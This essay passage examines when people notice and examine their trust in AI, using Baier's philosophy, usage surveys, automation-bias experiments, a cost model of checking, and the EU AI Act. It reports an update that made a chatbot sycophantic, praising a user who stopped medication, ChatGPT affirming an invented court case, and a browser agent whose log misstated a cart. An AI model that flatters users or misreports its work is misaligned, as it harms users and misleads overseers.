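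Baier allows that firms can be trusted, which makes it harder to exclude assistants altogether. A firm has no feelings. Its good will may consist in the concern of the people who work there, but then an assistant might carry out its developers' concern in a similar way. Or perhaps its good will consists in policies that reliably give weight to customers' interests, even in cases nobody foresaw, and an assistant might come to have something like that. Hatherley avoids this difficulty by discussing only trust between persons. An important difference remains, because a firm contains people who can explain its conduct and feel ashamed of it. The comparison shows that, on Baier's definition, having no feelings is not enough to rule an assistant out, though it doesn't show that any present assistant has good will.

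### How far the remark about air carries over

People may not notice trust or reliance until something fails, so part of Baier's remark applies to AI systems on every view. On Hatherley's and Ryan's views, the woman who missed her appointment discovers only that she had been relying on her assistant. Ryan quotes Jones's observation that between trust and distrust lie "various forms of relying on and taking for granted", and the woman had been taking her assistant for granted. On their views, the assistant can surprise her but not betray her, and the polluted air in Baier's comparison can correspond only to a hidden defect.

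The remark applies most fully if the company is the object of trust. Companies can be careless or exploit people, and they can hide it. When the woman misses her appointment, she may realise that she had been counting on people she has never met to make the assistant ask before moving a medical appointment. Baier's shoppers made the same kind of discovery, and hers can be just as hard to interpret. The missed appointment may be due to careless design, a rare error, or her own failure to mark it as important.

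On Nguyen's account, the remark is about unquestioned reliance, so it applies directly to the assistant. The woman's ability to use her calendar without checking it is what becomes scarce. Like Nguyen after his accident, she may lose this ability even if the mistake was a freak event and the assistant is as accurate as before. She may also keep it when she shouldn't, if the company changes the assistant and she doesn't notice.

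Users may also differ in whether they trust the assistant or only rely on it. Suppose somebody had asked the woman, the day before her appointment, why she never checked her calendar. She might have said that the assistant had never been wrong, which would mean she was relying on its record, as Kant's neighbours relied on his habits. She might have said that the company would lose customers if the assistant made mistakes, which would mean she was relying on the company's interest in profit, as one relies on a shopkeeper's. Or she might have said that the assistant knew how ill she had been and was looking out for her. She would then have been trusting it in Baier's sense, and the missed appointment would give her reason to ask whether it had ever looked out for her.

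## When people examine their trust in AI

In the example, nobody asked the woman about her calendar, and she thought about her assistant only after she lost an appointment because of it. If Baier's remark about air holds for AI, most users examine their dependence on it only after a failure like this. Hardly anyone seems to have applied the remark to AI directly. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*. They describe a view on which trust exists before anyone deliberates, and cite Baier and Luhmann for the idea that such trust "only shows itself in times of crisis", but they do not ask whether this is true of people who use AI.

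Baier did not write about chatbots, so applying her account to them is an interpretation. The resulting hypothesis is that users seldom check what an AI system tells them until they encounter a failure, after which they start checking.

By contrast, the computer science paper *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) holds that a person trusts an AI model only if she sees that it might do something she would not want. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score, for example, has to understand that the score could be wrong. By this definition, users who have never thought about errors do not yet trust the system, and Luhmann would agree. Users who do trust it did not need a failure to notice the risk. We would need evidence to know how many users are in each group.

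### Worried people who use it anyway

Americans are suspicious of AI in general. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Because answers to such questions shift with the wording, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five national surveys that asked in different ways. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, though many people take a middle answer if they can, as 37% did in one survey by the Pew Research Center. In that survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

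Over the same period people have used AI more. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who used it daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that roughly one adult in four used chatbots every day. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found a similar pattern between countries, which it called the "Paradox of the Worried West". People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid of what AI would do.

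A comparison of countries cannot show that the same people are both worried about AI and dependent on it. Some worried people may avoid it. Another Gallup study, of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, gives some reason to think so. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% of them had used AI to look things up and 68% had asked it for advice. But in the United States, Canada and Britain, only 20% used it daily, and nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month.

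People may also worry about one thing and depend on another. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may have jobs or wars in mind, and still believe every word a chatbot tells her about removing a wine stain. The largest international survey suggests that many people combine the two. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Respondents doubted AI's safety, security and ethical use more than its technical ability to give helpful output. Much of the apparent paradox disappears when we ask, as Baier does, what we trust somebody *with*.

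Suspicion might still keep people away from AI where they think the stakes are high. In Labow's poll, only 21% of adults had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot before the 2026 midterm elections, and only 10% to decide whom to vote for. These low figures could reflect caution, but they are weak evidence of distrust because most voters have other sources of information and many had probably made up their minds.

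### Whether they rely without trusting

The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 66% of respondents used AI intentionally with some regularity, while 46% were willing to trust it. At least one respondent in five therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

These people resemble Baier's customers after the poisonings, and some also feel they have little choice. Half of the employees in the study feared being left behind if they did not use AI, and more than three-quarters of the students had felt unable to complete their work without it.

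A customer who distrusts food will at least check the seal on the jar, so we might expect people who distrust AI to check its output. In the Melbourne study, 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Some of the 66% may have skipped the check only occasionally. Still, so many people are wary of AI, and so many don't check it, that some must tell researchers they distrust it and then use it at work as if they trusted it.

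Lagerspetz and Hertzberg would say that these employees trust AI, since on their view trust shows in the precautions a person does not take. Baltes, Speith and colleagues warn against that inference in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025). They criticise studies that measure programmers' trust by how much generated code they accept. Employees of companies that sell AI tools wrote some of these studies. A programmer may accept code because she is short of time or because a mistake would matter little. Many programmers use the tools while doubting their accuracy. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, 84% used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it.

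So using AI while worrying about it fits Baier's phrase about relying where we no longer trust, but only for some users. An employee who pastes in a summary unread because her manager wants the report by five is relying on it, perhaps with a guilty conscience. Another employee does the same because she has not considered that the summary might be wrong. A survey that counts unchecked output does not distinguish between them. Someone would have to ask each employee why she did not check, as with the woman asked about her calendar.

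People who notice AI's failures do not necessarily stop using it. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Yet more Americans get news this way than in 2025. They may be checking more carefully than before, or they may have decided that other sources, such as newspapers and relatives, are sometimes wrong too.

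It is also unclear how many of the other 43% have seen inaccurate news without recognising it. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union had journalists from 22 public broadcasters examine about 3,000 AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, often with the sources. Assistants have changed since then, and the journalists counted faults that an ordinary reader would not mind. But because the journalists were looking for faults and knew the stories, they probably also caught some that an ordinary reader would miss.

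### What people do with an answer

Few studies have observed people deciding whether to check what an AI tells them, and some of the best behavioural evidence comes from web browsing. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb of Pew analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits.

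People didn't necessarily need to check the other 99%. Someone who wants to know when a film came out has little reason to read further, and some users may have recognised the answer as right. But the sources were one click away, and users would presumably have opened more of them if they had often wondered whether a summary was true.

Several writers have suggested why the doubt does not arise. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that many readers take fluent writing as a sign of truth, and that AI answers gain credibility by appearing inside search engines and email programs that people already trust. Powers, Urquhart and colleagues (2025), in *What's It Like to Trust an LLM*, think that search engines and voice assistants had "softened up" the public before ChatGPT appeared. If they are right, users extended their existing trust in these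 tools to a new kind of machine.

Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, adds that the usual ways of deciding whether to believe a source run into a new problem with chatbots. Bad spelling and wild claims warn a reader that a website may be unreliable. But a chatbot can describe a made-up court case in the same competent prose it uses for a real one, so the reader gets no such warning. This makes AI a hard case for the idea that people notice their trust when it fails, because a chatbot's failures often look exactly like its successes.

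The most detailed evidence about what prompts people to check an AI's work comes from *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University (2025). They questioned 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. For each task, the workers said whether they had thought critically, how much effort that took, and how confident they were in the AI and in themselves. Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

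The workers also said they checked the AI's output to improve the quality of their work, avoid bad consequences, and develop their skills. One woman had ChatGPT help with a performance review, then went over the text because she feared submitting something that would get her suspended. She was thinking of a failure that had not happened. Others did not check because they thought the task trivial, had no time, or did not know enough to judge the result.

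The survey relies on what people remembered and were willing to say, and it cannot show that confidence causes carelessness. A worker who has compared fifty summaries with the originals and found them accurate has good reason to be confident and to read the fifty-first less closely. Her trust may be calibrated, meaning as strong as the system's reliability warrants. A colleague who has never compared any may be just as confident, and the survey would record the same low effort for both.

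Knowing a subject helps people check an AI's work. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers used AI tools on large software projects they had known for years. They accepted fewer than 44% of the tools' suggestions, and three-quarters of them said they read every line of code the AI produced. They would have to keep working with the code, so expertise was probably not their only reason for checking it.

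Expertise does not always protect people from AI's errors, though. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The doctors had all recently taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors missed some of the errors and scored 73% on average, while the doctors who saw only sound recommendations scored 85%.

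### What a visible error does

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied how people monitor machines that rarely fail. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people carry out a simulated flying task while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. People noticed about four-fifths of the faults the system missed when its reliability kept changing, but about a third when its reliability stayed the same. When they had nothing to do except watch the engines, they caught nearly all the faults. Parasuraman and his colleagues called the inattention complacency, though some of it may have been a sensible decision by busy people to leave the engines to the system.

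This supports the first part of the hypothesis, since people watched an unsteady system more closely than a steady one. It also suggests that as AI systems make fewer mistakes, each remaining mistake may be more likely to go unnoticed, because users have less practice finding mistakes and more reason to attend to something else.

Older research has examined the second part of the hypothesis, that an error makes people start checking. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example of how well business school applicants would do as students. Some people first watched the model make forecasts. Having seen its mistakes, they were less willing to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than the human. They lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the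 same mistakes.

Later work limited this conclusion. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible because these participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may start out trusting a machine more than a person but lose that trust sooner.

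How long the loss of trust lasts seems to depend on the error. Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) had people bet small sums on whether an AI system's answers were right, after seeing the system's stated confidence. A few confidently wrong answers made people more reluctant to bet on the system, and their trust recovered very slowly. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (2024), Patricia Kahr and colleagues had 208 participants judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI system's advice. Trust fell after an error, whether it came early or late, but soon returned. Participants followed the advice less only if the error came early.

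The experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why trust recovered slowly in one and quickly in the other. A plausible reason is that Dhuliawala's participants learned not only that the system made mistakes but also that it could be confident when it was wrong, so its confidence became a less useful guide to every later answer. In Kahr's experiment the advice was mostly good, and an isolated mistake gave participants no reason to treat the rest differently.

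In these experiments, the researchers told people when the system had been wrong or made it obvious, which often doesn't happen in everyday use. If a user gets a wrong answer from a chatbot about whether two medicines are safe together, and takes them without ill effects, she will count the answer as a success. Most experiments also measure whether people trust the system less or follow its advice less, and neither shows that they check its answers. Someone who has lost faith in a chatbot may reject its next answer without reading it, and so examine it no more than someone who accepts everything.

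### An update that flattered its users

One AI failure drew public attention within days, and OpenAI published an unusually full account of it. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Over the weekend, users posted many examples of the model's absurd praise on social media. In one widely shared exchange, it encouraged a user to invest in a business selling excrement on a stick. In another, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking medication. On Sunday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic and annoying. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

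In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that week, OpenAI reported that the new version had done well in automated evaluations, and that a small group of users who compared it with the old one seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

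OpenAI thought several changes had together caused the flattery. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the signal rewarded agreement. It also weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery.

The case fits the idea of "polluted" trust well, if that means people go on trusting while something works against their interests. The update gave users more warmth and encouragement, which feel like good will, but less of what else a friend with good will would provide, such as advice to keep taking the medicine. As with Baier's friendly firm, users could not tell from the pleasant feeling whether anyone was looking after them. Their own approval had helped to produce the problem. The main difference is that nobody seems to have meant to exploit them. The fault arose while a company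 was trying to please people, which Baier's account of disguised ill will does not quite cover.

People noticed the flattery in about two days, which seems to support Baier's remark about air, but this flattery was very crude. Altman's message implies that at least one earlier update had pushed the model in the same direction, and that update had stayed in place for weeks. The users in the comparison test did not object either. They were enjoying a conversation, and each saw only their own praise, which might have been deserved. Flattery becomes obvious when many people compare notes and find that they have all received the same lavish praise.

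How people noticed also matters. Regular users could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before, like Baier's newcomer to a tense neighbourhood. Others set out to test it, and the people who proposed the excrement business probably didn't want advice on it. The expert testers had sensed a change before any public failure. Some people did examine the system because it had disappointed them, but much of what people noticed came from comparison and deliberate testing.

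The discovery did not end people's attachment either. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company soon gave paying customers access to it again. Some had valued its warmth even though they knew about the April episode.

### Checking before there is a failure

Interfaces can prompt people to check too. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions using an AI search tool. When the tool began an answer with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Kim and another group of colleagues compared answers with and without explanations and sources in an experiment with 308 people (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the tool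 gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

The contradiction is a small failure that users can see for themselves. The sources and the expressions of doubt also affected what people accepted, though they are not failures. These cues are useful only to the extent that they reflect whether an answer is correct. If every answer begins with a statement of uncertainty, those statements soon become as easy to ignore as the small print under a chat window.

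A request is sometimes enough to make people examine an AI. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. An employer or a teacher could make a similar request.

People may become suspicious of an AI system for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a system that estimates a person's risk of future illness. Independent agencies have certified it, and it has made no known mistakes. A customer who knows that a health insurer uses it to set premiums still has reason to distrust it, because the insurer gains when the estimate is too high. This resembles Levine's finding that people suspect others of lying when they see a motive.

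News reports let people learn from failures they did not suffer. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers submitted a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had doubted a decision and asked ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. The invention was discovered because the opposing lawyers, and then the court, could not find the decisions. A judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023, and newspapers around the world covered it.

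The fine did not end the practice among lawyers, which suggests that reading about a failure is not enough to make professionals check. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected hundreds of cases from around the world in which people gave courts material that AI had made up. Some of these people had no lawyer and might never have heard of *Mata*, but many were lawyers themselves. Nobody can count the lawyers who checked their citations because of the reports, so the warning may have done more good than these cases suggest. But it clearly did not reach everyone when a deadline was near and a citation looked plausible.

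Part of the reason may be that people expect somebody else to have checked. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) argues that the public comes to trust AI by trusting the rules and institutions around it to keep it trustworthy, rather than by carefully assessing particular systems. People see those rules at work when an institution punishes someone for breaking them. On this theory, a fine for a careless lawyer could warn other lawyers while reassuring everyone else that the courts are paying attention.

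### How much failure explains

The evidence supports the second part of the hypothesis better than the first. People who see an error usually trust the system less for a time, especially if the wrong answer was presented as certain. But the effect often fades, and many people who know about errors go on as before, including users who regularly find mistakes in the news they get from chatbots. The first part is too strong, because people who have experienced no failure also check the system when they fear for their jobs, know the subject well, get an answer worded as uncertain, or are asked to check.

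Many people who examine their trust in AI are guarding against failures they have heard of or can imagine. But they can think of a failure while everything is still going well, just as they can when they trust another person.

The hypothesis is also harder to test on AI than on missed appointments or stolen bags, because people discover many wrong AI answers only by checking. Suppose that one answer in 50 is wrong with no visible consequences, and that a user checks one in 20 at random. She will find an error about once in every 1,000 answers. If she waits for errors before she checks more often, she will probably wait a long time, and the system will seem more reliable to her the longer she waits. A user who checks every answer will find about 20 errors in the same 1,000. She will seem to confirm that failure makes people careful, although she was already careful before she found any errors.

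## Checking AI systems before anything has gone wrong

Someone who never checks an AI assistant will still notice some of its errors, such as a missed appointment. How soon she notices the first one depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how many of its errors are noticeable without checking. The figures below are illustrative calculations that assume errors are independent.

Suppose 1 in 200 of an AI assistant's answers is wrong, and a user notices 1 in 10 of the wrong ones. Her chance of noticing a failure on any one use is 1/200 × 1/10, or 1 in 2,000. On average, she first notices a failure after 2,000 uses, when she has received ten wrong answers. The developer then halves the error rate to 1 in 400, but the remaining errors are subtler and she notices only 1 in 50 of them. This could happen if the developer mainly fixes the errors that users complain about. On average, she now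 first notices a failure after 20,000 uses, when she has received fifty wrong answers.

The improved assistant is still better, since it makes 50 errors in 20,000 uses where the old one made 100. But it makes more errors before users notice one. Users who judged only by the failures they noticed would overestimate the old assistant's reliability by a factor of ten and the improved one's by a factor of fifty.

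Checking a random sample shortens the wait. Suppose the user checks 20% of the old assistant's answers and makes no mistakes in checking. She now misses a wrong answer only if the error does not become apparent on its own (a 90% chance) and she does not check the answer (an 80% chance). So she misses 72% of wrong answers and finds 28%.

| Assistant | First noticed failure, no checks | First noticed failure, 20% checked |
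|---|---|---|
| Old: 1 in 200 wrong, 1 error in 10 shows itself | after 2,000 uses and 10 wrong answers | after about 714 uses and 3.6 wrong answers |
| Improved: 1 in 400 wrong, 1 error in 50 shows itself | after 20,000 uses and 50 wrong answers | after about 1,852 uses and 4.6 wrong answers |

Checks make a bigger difference with the improved assistant, whose errors are harder to notice. Real errors also tend to cluster. An assistant that misreads one airline's dates may get them wrong every time, so finding one error can expose many others. But a user who seldom flies may never check an answer about that airline, and no user's checks catch every error.

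### Waiting for a sign of trouble

With the old assistant, the user would make about 143 checks before she noticed her first error. She might reasonably prefer to wait for a sign of trouble, because people delegate work to save time and constant checking uses up the time saved. Baier also feared that inspection could damage sound trust between people, but checking a calendar doesn't insult anyone. With AI, the main reason to wait is the time that checking takes.

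In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out when checking is worth the time it takes. In a hypothetical example, two analysts need a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, which would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks an AI draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst has saved another 28 minutes only if nobody has to deal with the two wrong figures later.

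In Lijo's model, checking saves time only if the share of drafts with errors is above κ/(c − R), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error, R is the time it takes to repair it, and c is the time somebody loses if it is missed. If these are 5, 10 and 600 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%. The old assistant is wrong only 0.5% of the time, so on these figures its user should not check it. She should check only if a missed error would take up more than 1,010 minutes, or about 17 hours, of somebody's time. Waiting until something goes wrong may therefore be sensible for restaurant bookings but not for drug doses.

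She has to know the error rate, but someone who waits for something to go wrong does not know it. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 0.85%, a user would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Not noticing a failure is much weaker evidence when nobody has checked the drafts. About 84% of people who never checked the old assistant would use it 352 times without noticing a failure, although it would make nearly two errors on average in that time.

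Overestimating an AI system's reliability also does more harm than underestimating it. On the same figures, if a worker believes that a system with frequent errors is ten times more reliable than it is, she spends about 12 minutes less on each task, but everyone together loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. If she believes it is ten times less reliable than it is, she wastes only about seven minutes. Lijo tested part of the model behind these estimates by having an AI system review AI drafts. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it supports the logic of the model more than any claim about how people behave.

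When someone decides not to check, someone else often suffers the consequences. The woman who missed her hospital appointment suffered them herself, but the careless analyst's wrong figures will cause problems for whoever uses the brief. Paaßen and colleagues apply Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger to this problem. A company that uses AI to decide on applications takes a risk, while the applicants, who had no say in the decision to use it, face a danger.

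In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model workers who weigh their own effort against their institution's standards. Some of these workers rationally delegate too much and check too little from the institution's point of view, even when the AI improves and none of them is biased. Real users show some sign of this trade-off. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature, found that people who expected to save more time were more willing to accept unchecked output, though the correlation was modest (0.30).

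People who check an AI system only after something has visibly gone wrong will miss any failure that looks like a success, such as a wrong summary that nobody compares with the original. They can also miss failures that happen to other people. Paaßen and colleagues point out that when an AI system is racially biased, white people may use it without noticing that they are trusting somebody to have trained it properly. The people it keeps failing are used to its failures and do not need to wait for a breakdown, but users for whom it works may never hear about their experience.

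### Keeping a standing distrust

People could stay wary of AI even while it seems to work. Paaßen and colleagues defend a version of this that they call healthy distrust. They argue that experts can certify that a system is accurate, fair and secure, but not that whoever uses it has the affected person's interests at heart. In their example of the health insurer, the customer distrusts a particular use of the system, so she can still trust it for the tasks its developers trained it to do.

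They add that anyone who oversees an AI system must expect that it could fail, or she will have no reason to step in. But she cannot question everything at once. Paaßen and colleagues draw on Wittgenstein to argue that "each form of distrust needs to trust something else". A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis relies on her own experience of the disease, and a computer scientist who knows nothing about the disease may still recognise a flaw in the image that would mislead the system. A patient with neither kind of knowledge can be uneasy without knowing which answer to doubt.

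This makes healthy distrust less demanding than permanent suspicion, but harder to achieve. It also resembles the watchful distrust that Baier defended for people with little power, since it gives them a reason to be wary before anyone has proved that a company is exploiting them.

The duty to distrust AI systems requires individuals to find the time and knowledge to do so, and even then some cannot act on their distrust. An employee's workplace may require her to follow an AI recommendation, and somebody who needs welfare payments can't refuse the system that processes her claim. Paaßen and colleagues accept that the duty can become too heavy a burden and that people also need institutions and regulation.

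They also consider the objection that distrust will keep people from using systems that would help them. They reply that a delay is worth it for many current uses of AI, given the record of discrimination, surveillance and data theft. The reply is persuasive when a government is deciding whether to introduce a system. It helps less when a doctor already has a useful system and must decide which of today's results to check, because she needs to distrust wrong answers more than right ones.

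Psychologists' results suggest that general distrust doesn't achieve this. Paaßen and colleagues cite Ruth Mayo, who calls distrust a "double-edged sword" because it makes people more alert to false information but also more likely to reject true information. The research on suspicious listeners and lies found the same pattern. Mayo recommends pausing to consider whether information is accurate before accepting or rejecting it, but this works only for people who know enough about the subject.

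People can also look for errors and miss them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had little confidence in its answers, 76 of which were wrong. The model's help made people more accurate on the questions it had right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it had wrong, where human judgement was most needed. People who saw its wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

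Better AI may make this problem worse, because its errors would be rarer and people are bad at finding rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, where one item in ten was a target, people missed more than half of the targets on average. Combining several people's judgements did not fix this, since a majority vote is wrong when most of the voters are. Checking an AI's answers differs from labelling data, but a person who reads hundreds of correct answers to find one error is also looking for something rare.

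### Prompts that make users stop

Developers can try to build distrust into the interface, most simply by adding a disclaimer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a disclaimer with highlighting the parts of an answer the model was uncertain about, and with giving the reasoning but leaving users to work out the answer. The 400 participants solved logic problems from the American law school admission test and estimated numbers from images. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, concludes from this experiment that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behavior. Methods that slow people down can change how much they rely on AI in general without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

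A more demanding method is a cognitive forcing function, which makes users think about something before they can continue. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing projects. The researchers had put errors into three of the five. One group had to identify assumptions behind the AI's plan, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

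Participants who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often. They did significantly better than those who answered the what-if question, but not significantly better than the control group. A further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and projects linked the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback than no prompt. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that merely adding a question will help people catch more errors. Participants found the two prompts together more helpful than either alone, which suggests that a developer can't choose a prompt by asking users which one they like.

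Developers can also make checking easier instead of urging people to do more of it. In Lijo's model, if the user of the old assistant needed two and a half minutes to find an error instead of five, the threshold for checking would fall from 0.85% to 0.42%, and an assistant that was wrong once in 200 answers would become worth checking. By contrast, if an assistant becomes more accurate but still needs checking, sensible workers check less, and about as many errors slip through as before. Lijo concludes that a better assistant makes the work "faster, not cleaner". The earlier finding that people relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources also supports making checks easier.

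But a convenient check can reassure people without helping them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and lists its steps. In their first study, one participant wanted a pizza and side dishes in an online shopping cart. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items, but the cart contained only two. Even with a person overseeing the agent, ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer.

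The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's approach had been reasonable. The studies were small, but a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent found a similar result. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), they were confident while missing hidden defects because they ran generic checks that were not designed to expose those defects.

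A system's accuracy may be a poor guide to how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A user with one of these systems could not easily discover which she had, but an organisation that tested both could tell her.

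### Letting institutions check for everyone

Institutions can combine reports of failures that a single user would see too rarely to recognise. Suppose a million people each ask the improved assistant one question, and it gives about 2,500 wrong answers, of which users notice about 50. One person would have to use it 20,000 times, on average, to notice a failure. An organisation that received everyone's reports could have dozens on the first day, though none about the 2,450 wrong answers that nobody noticed.

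Independent evaluators can find some of those errors by asking questions whose answers they already know, much as the European Broadcasting Union's journalists checked answers about news stories they knew. The evaluators and the companies they test pay for this first, and may pass the cost on to customers or taxpayers. Inspectors may also ask for the kind of irrelevant detail O'Neill complained about. But one good evaluation can spare millions of users from repeating the same checks.

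Evaluators miss problems they don't test for, as OpenAI did with flattery. An evaluation can also go out of date when the developer changes the system. An evaluator can find that an assistant handles calendars well without learning that, for one user, a hospital appointment matters more than a meeting.

The European Union's AI Act provides for several kinds of outside check and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or set health insurance premiums. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice published with draft guidance, companies that provide such systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Commission wants this to reveal risks early and "build public trust". However, companies can report only failures that somebody has noticed. Reporting can stop one hospital from repeating another's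 mistake, but it does little about an error that both overlook.

The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police, migration and border authorities from this requirement as disproportionate.

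The two-person rule requires people to do something specific, and an inspector can find out whether they did it. It should catch more errors than a single check, though perhaps not many more. If each person overlooked half of the false matches, a quarter would get past both, or more if the two tended to overlook the same ones.

The duty on automation bias is weaker. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that authorities will struggle to enforce an awareness requirement, and that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. The research on warnings gives another reason for doubt. If warnings affect awareness more than behaviour, a company could make its overseers fully aware of automation bias while they go on approving wrong results. An employer that gives each overseer two hundred cases a day may cause more bias than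 any training can undo.

Most of these duties had not begun to apply by December 2026. Incident reporting was due to start that August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates for incident reporting. The regulation attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies meant to assess whether systems comply.

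The regulation also softened companies' duty to *ensure* that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now only have to take measures that support their staff's learning. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the postponement does not suspend the Act's bans on certain uses of AI or its duties on developers of general-purpose models.

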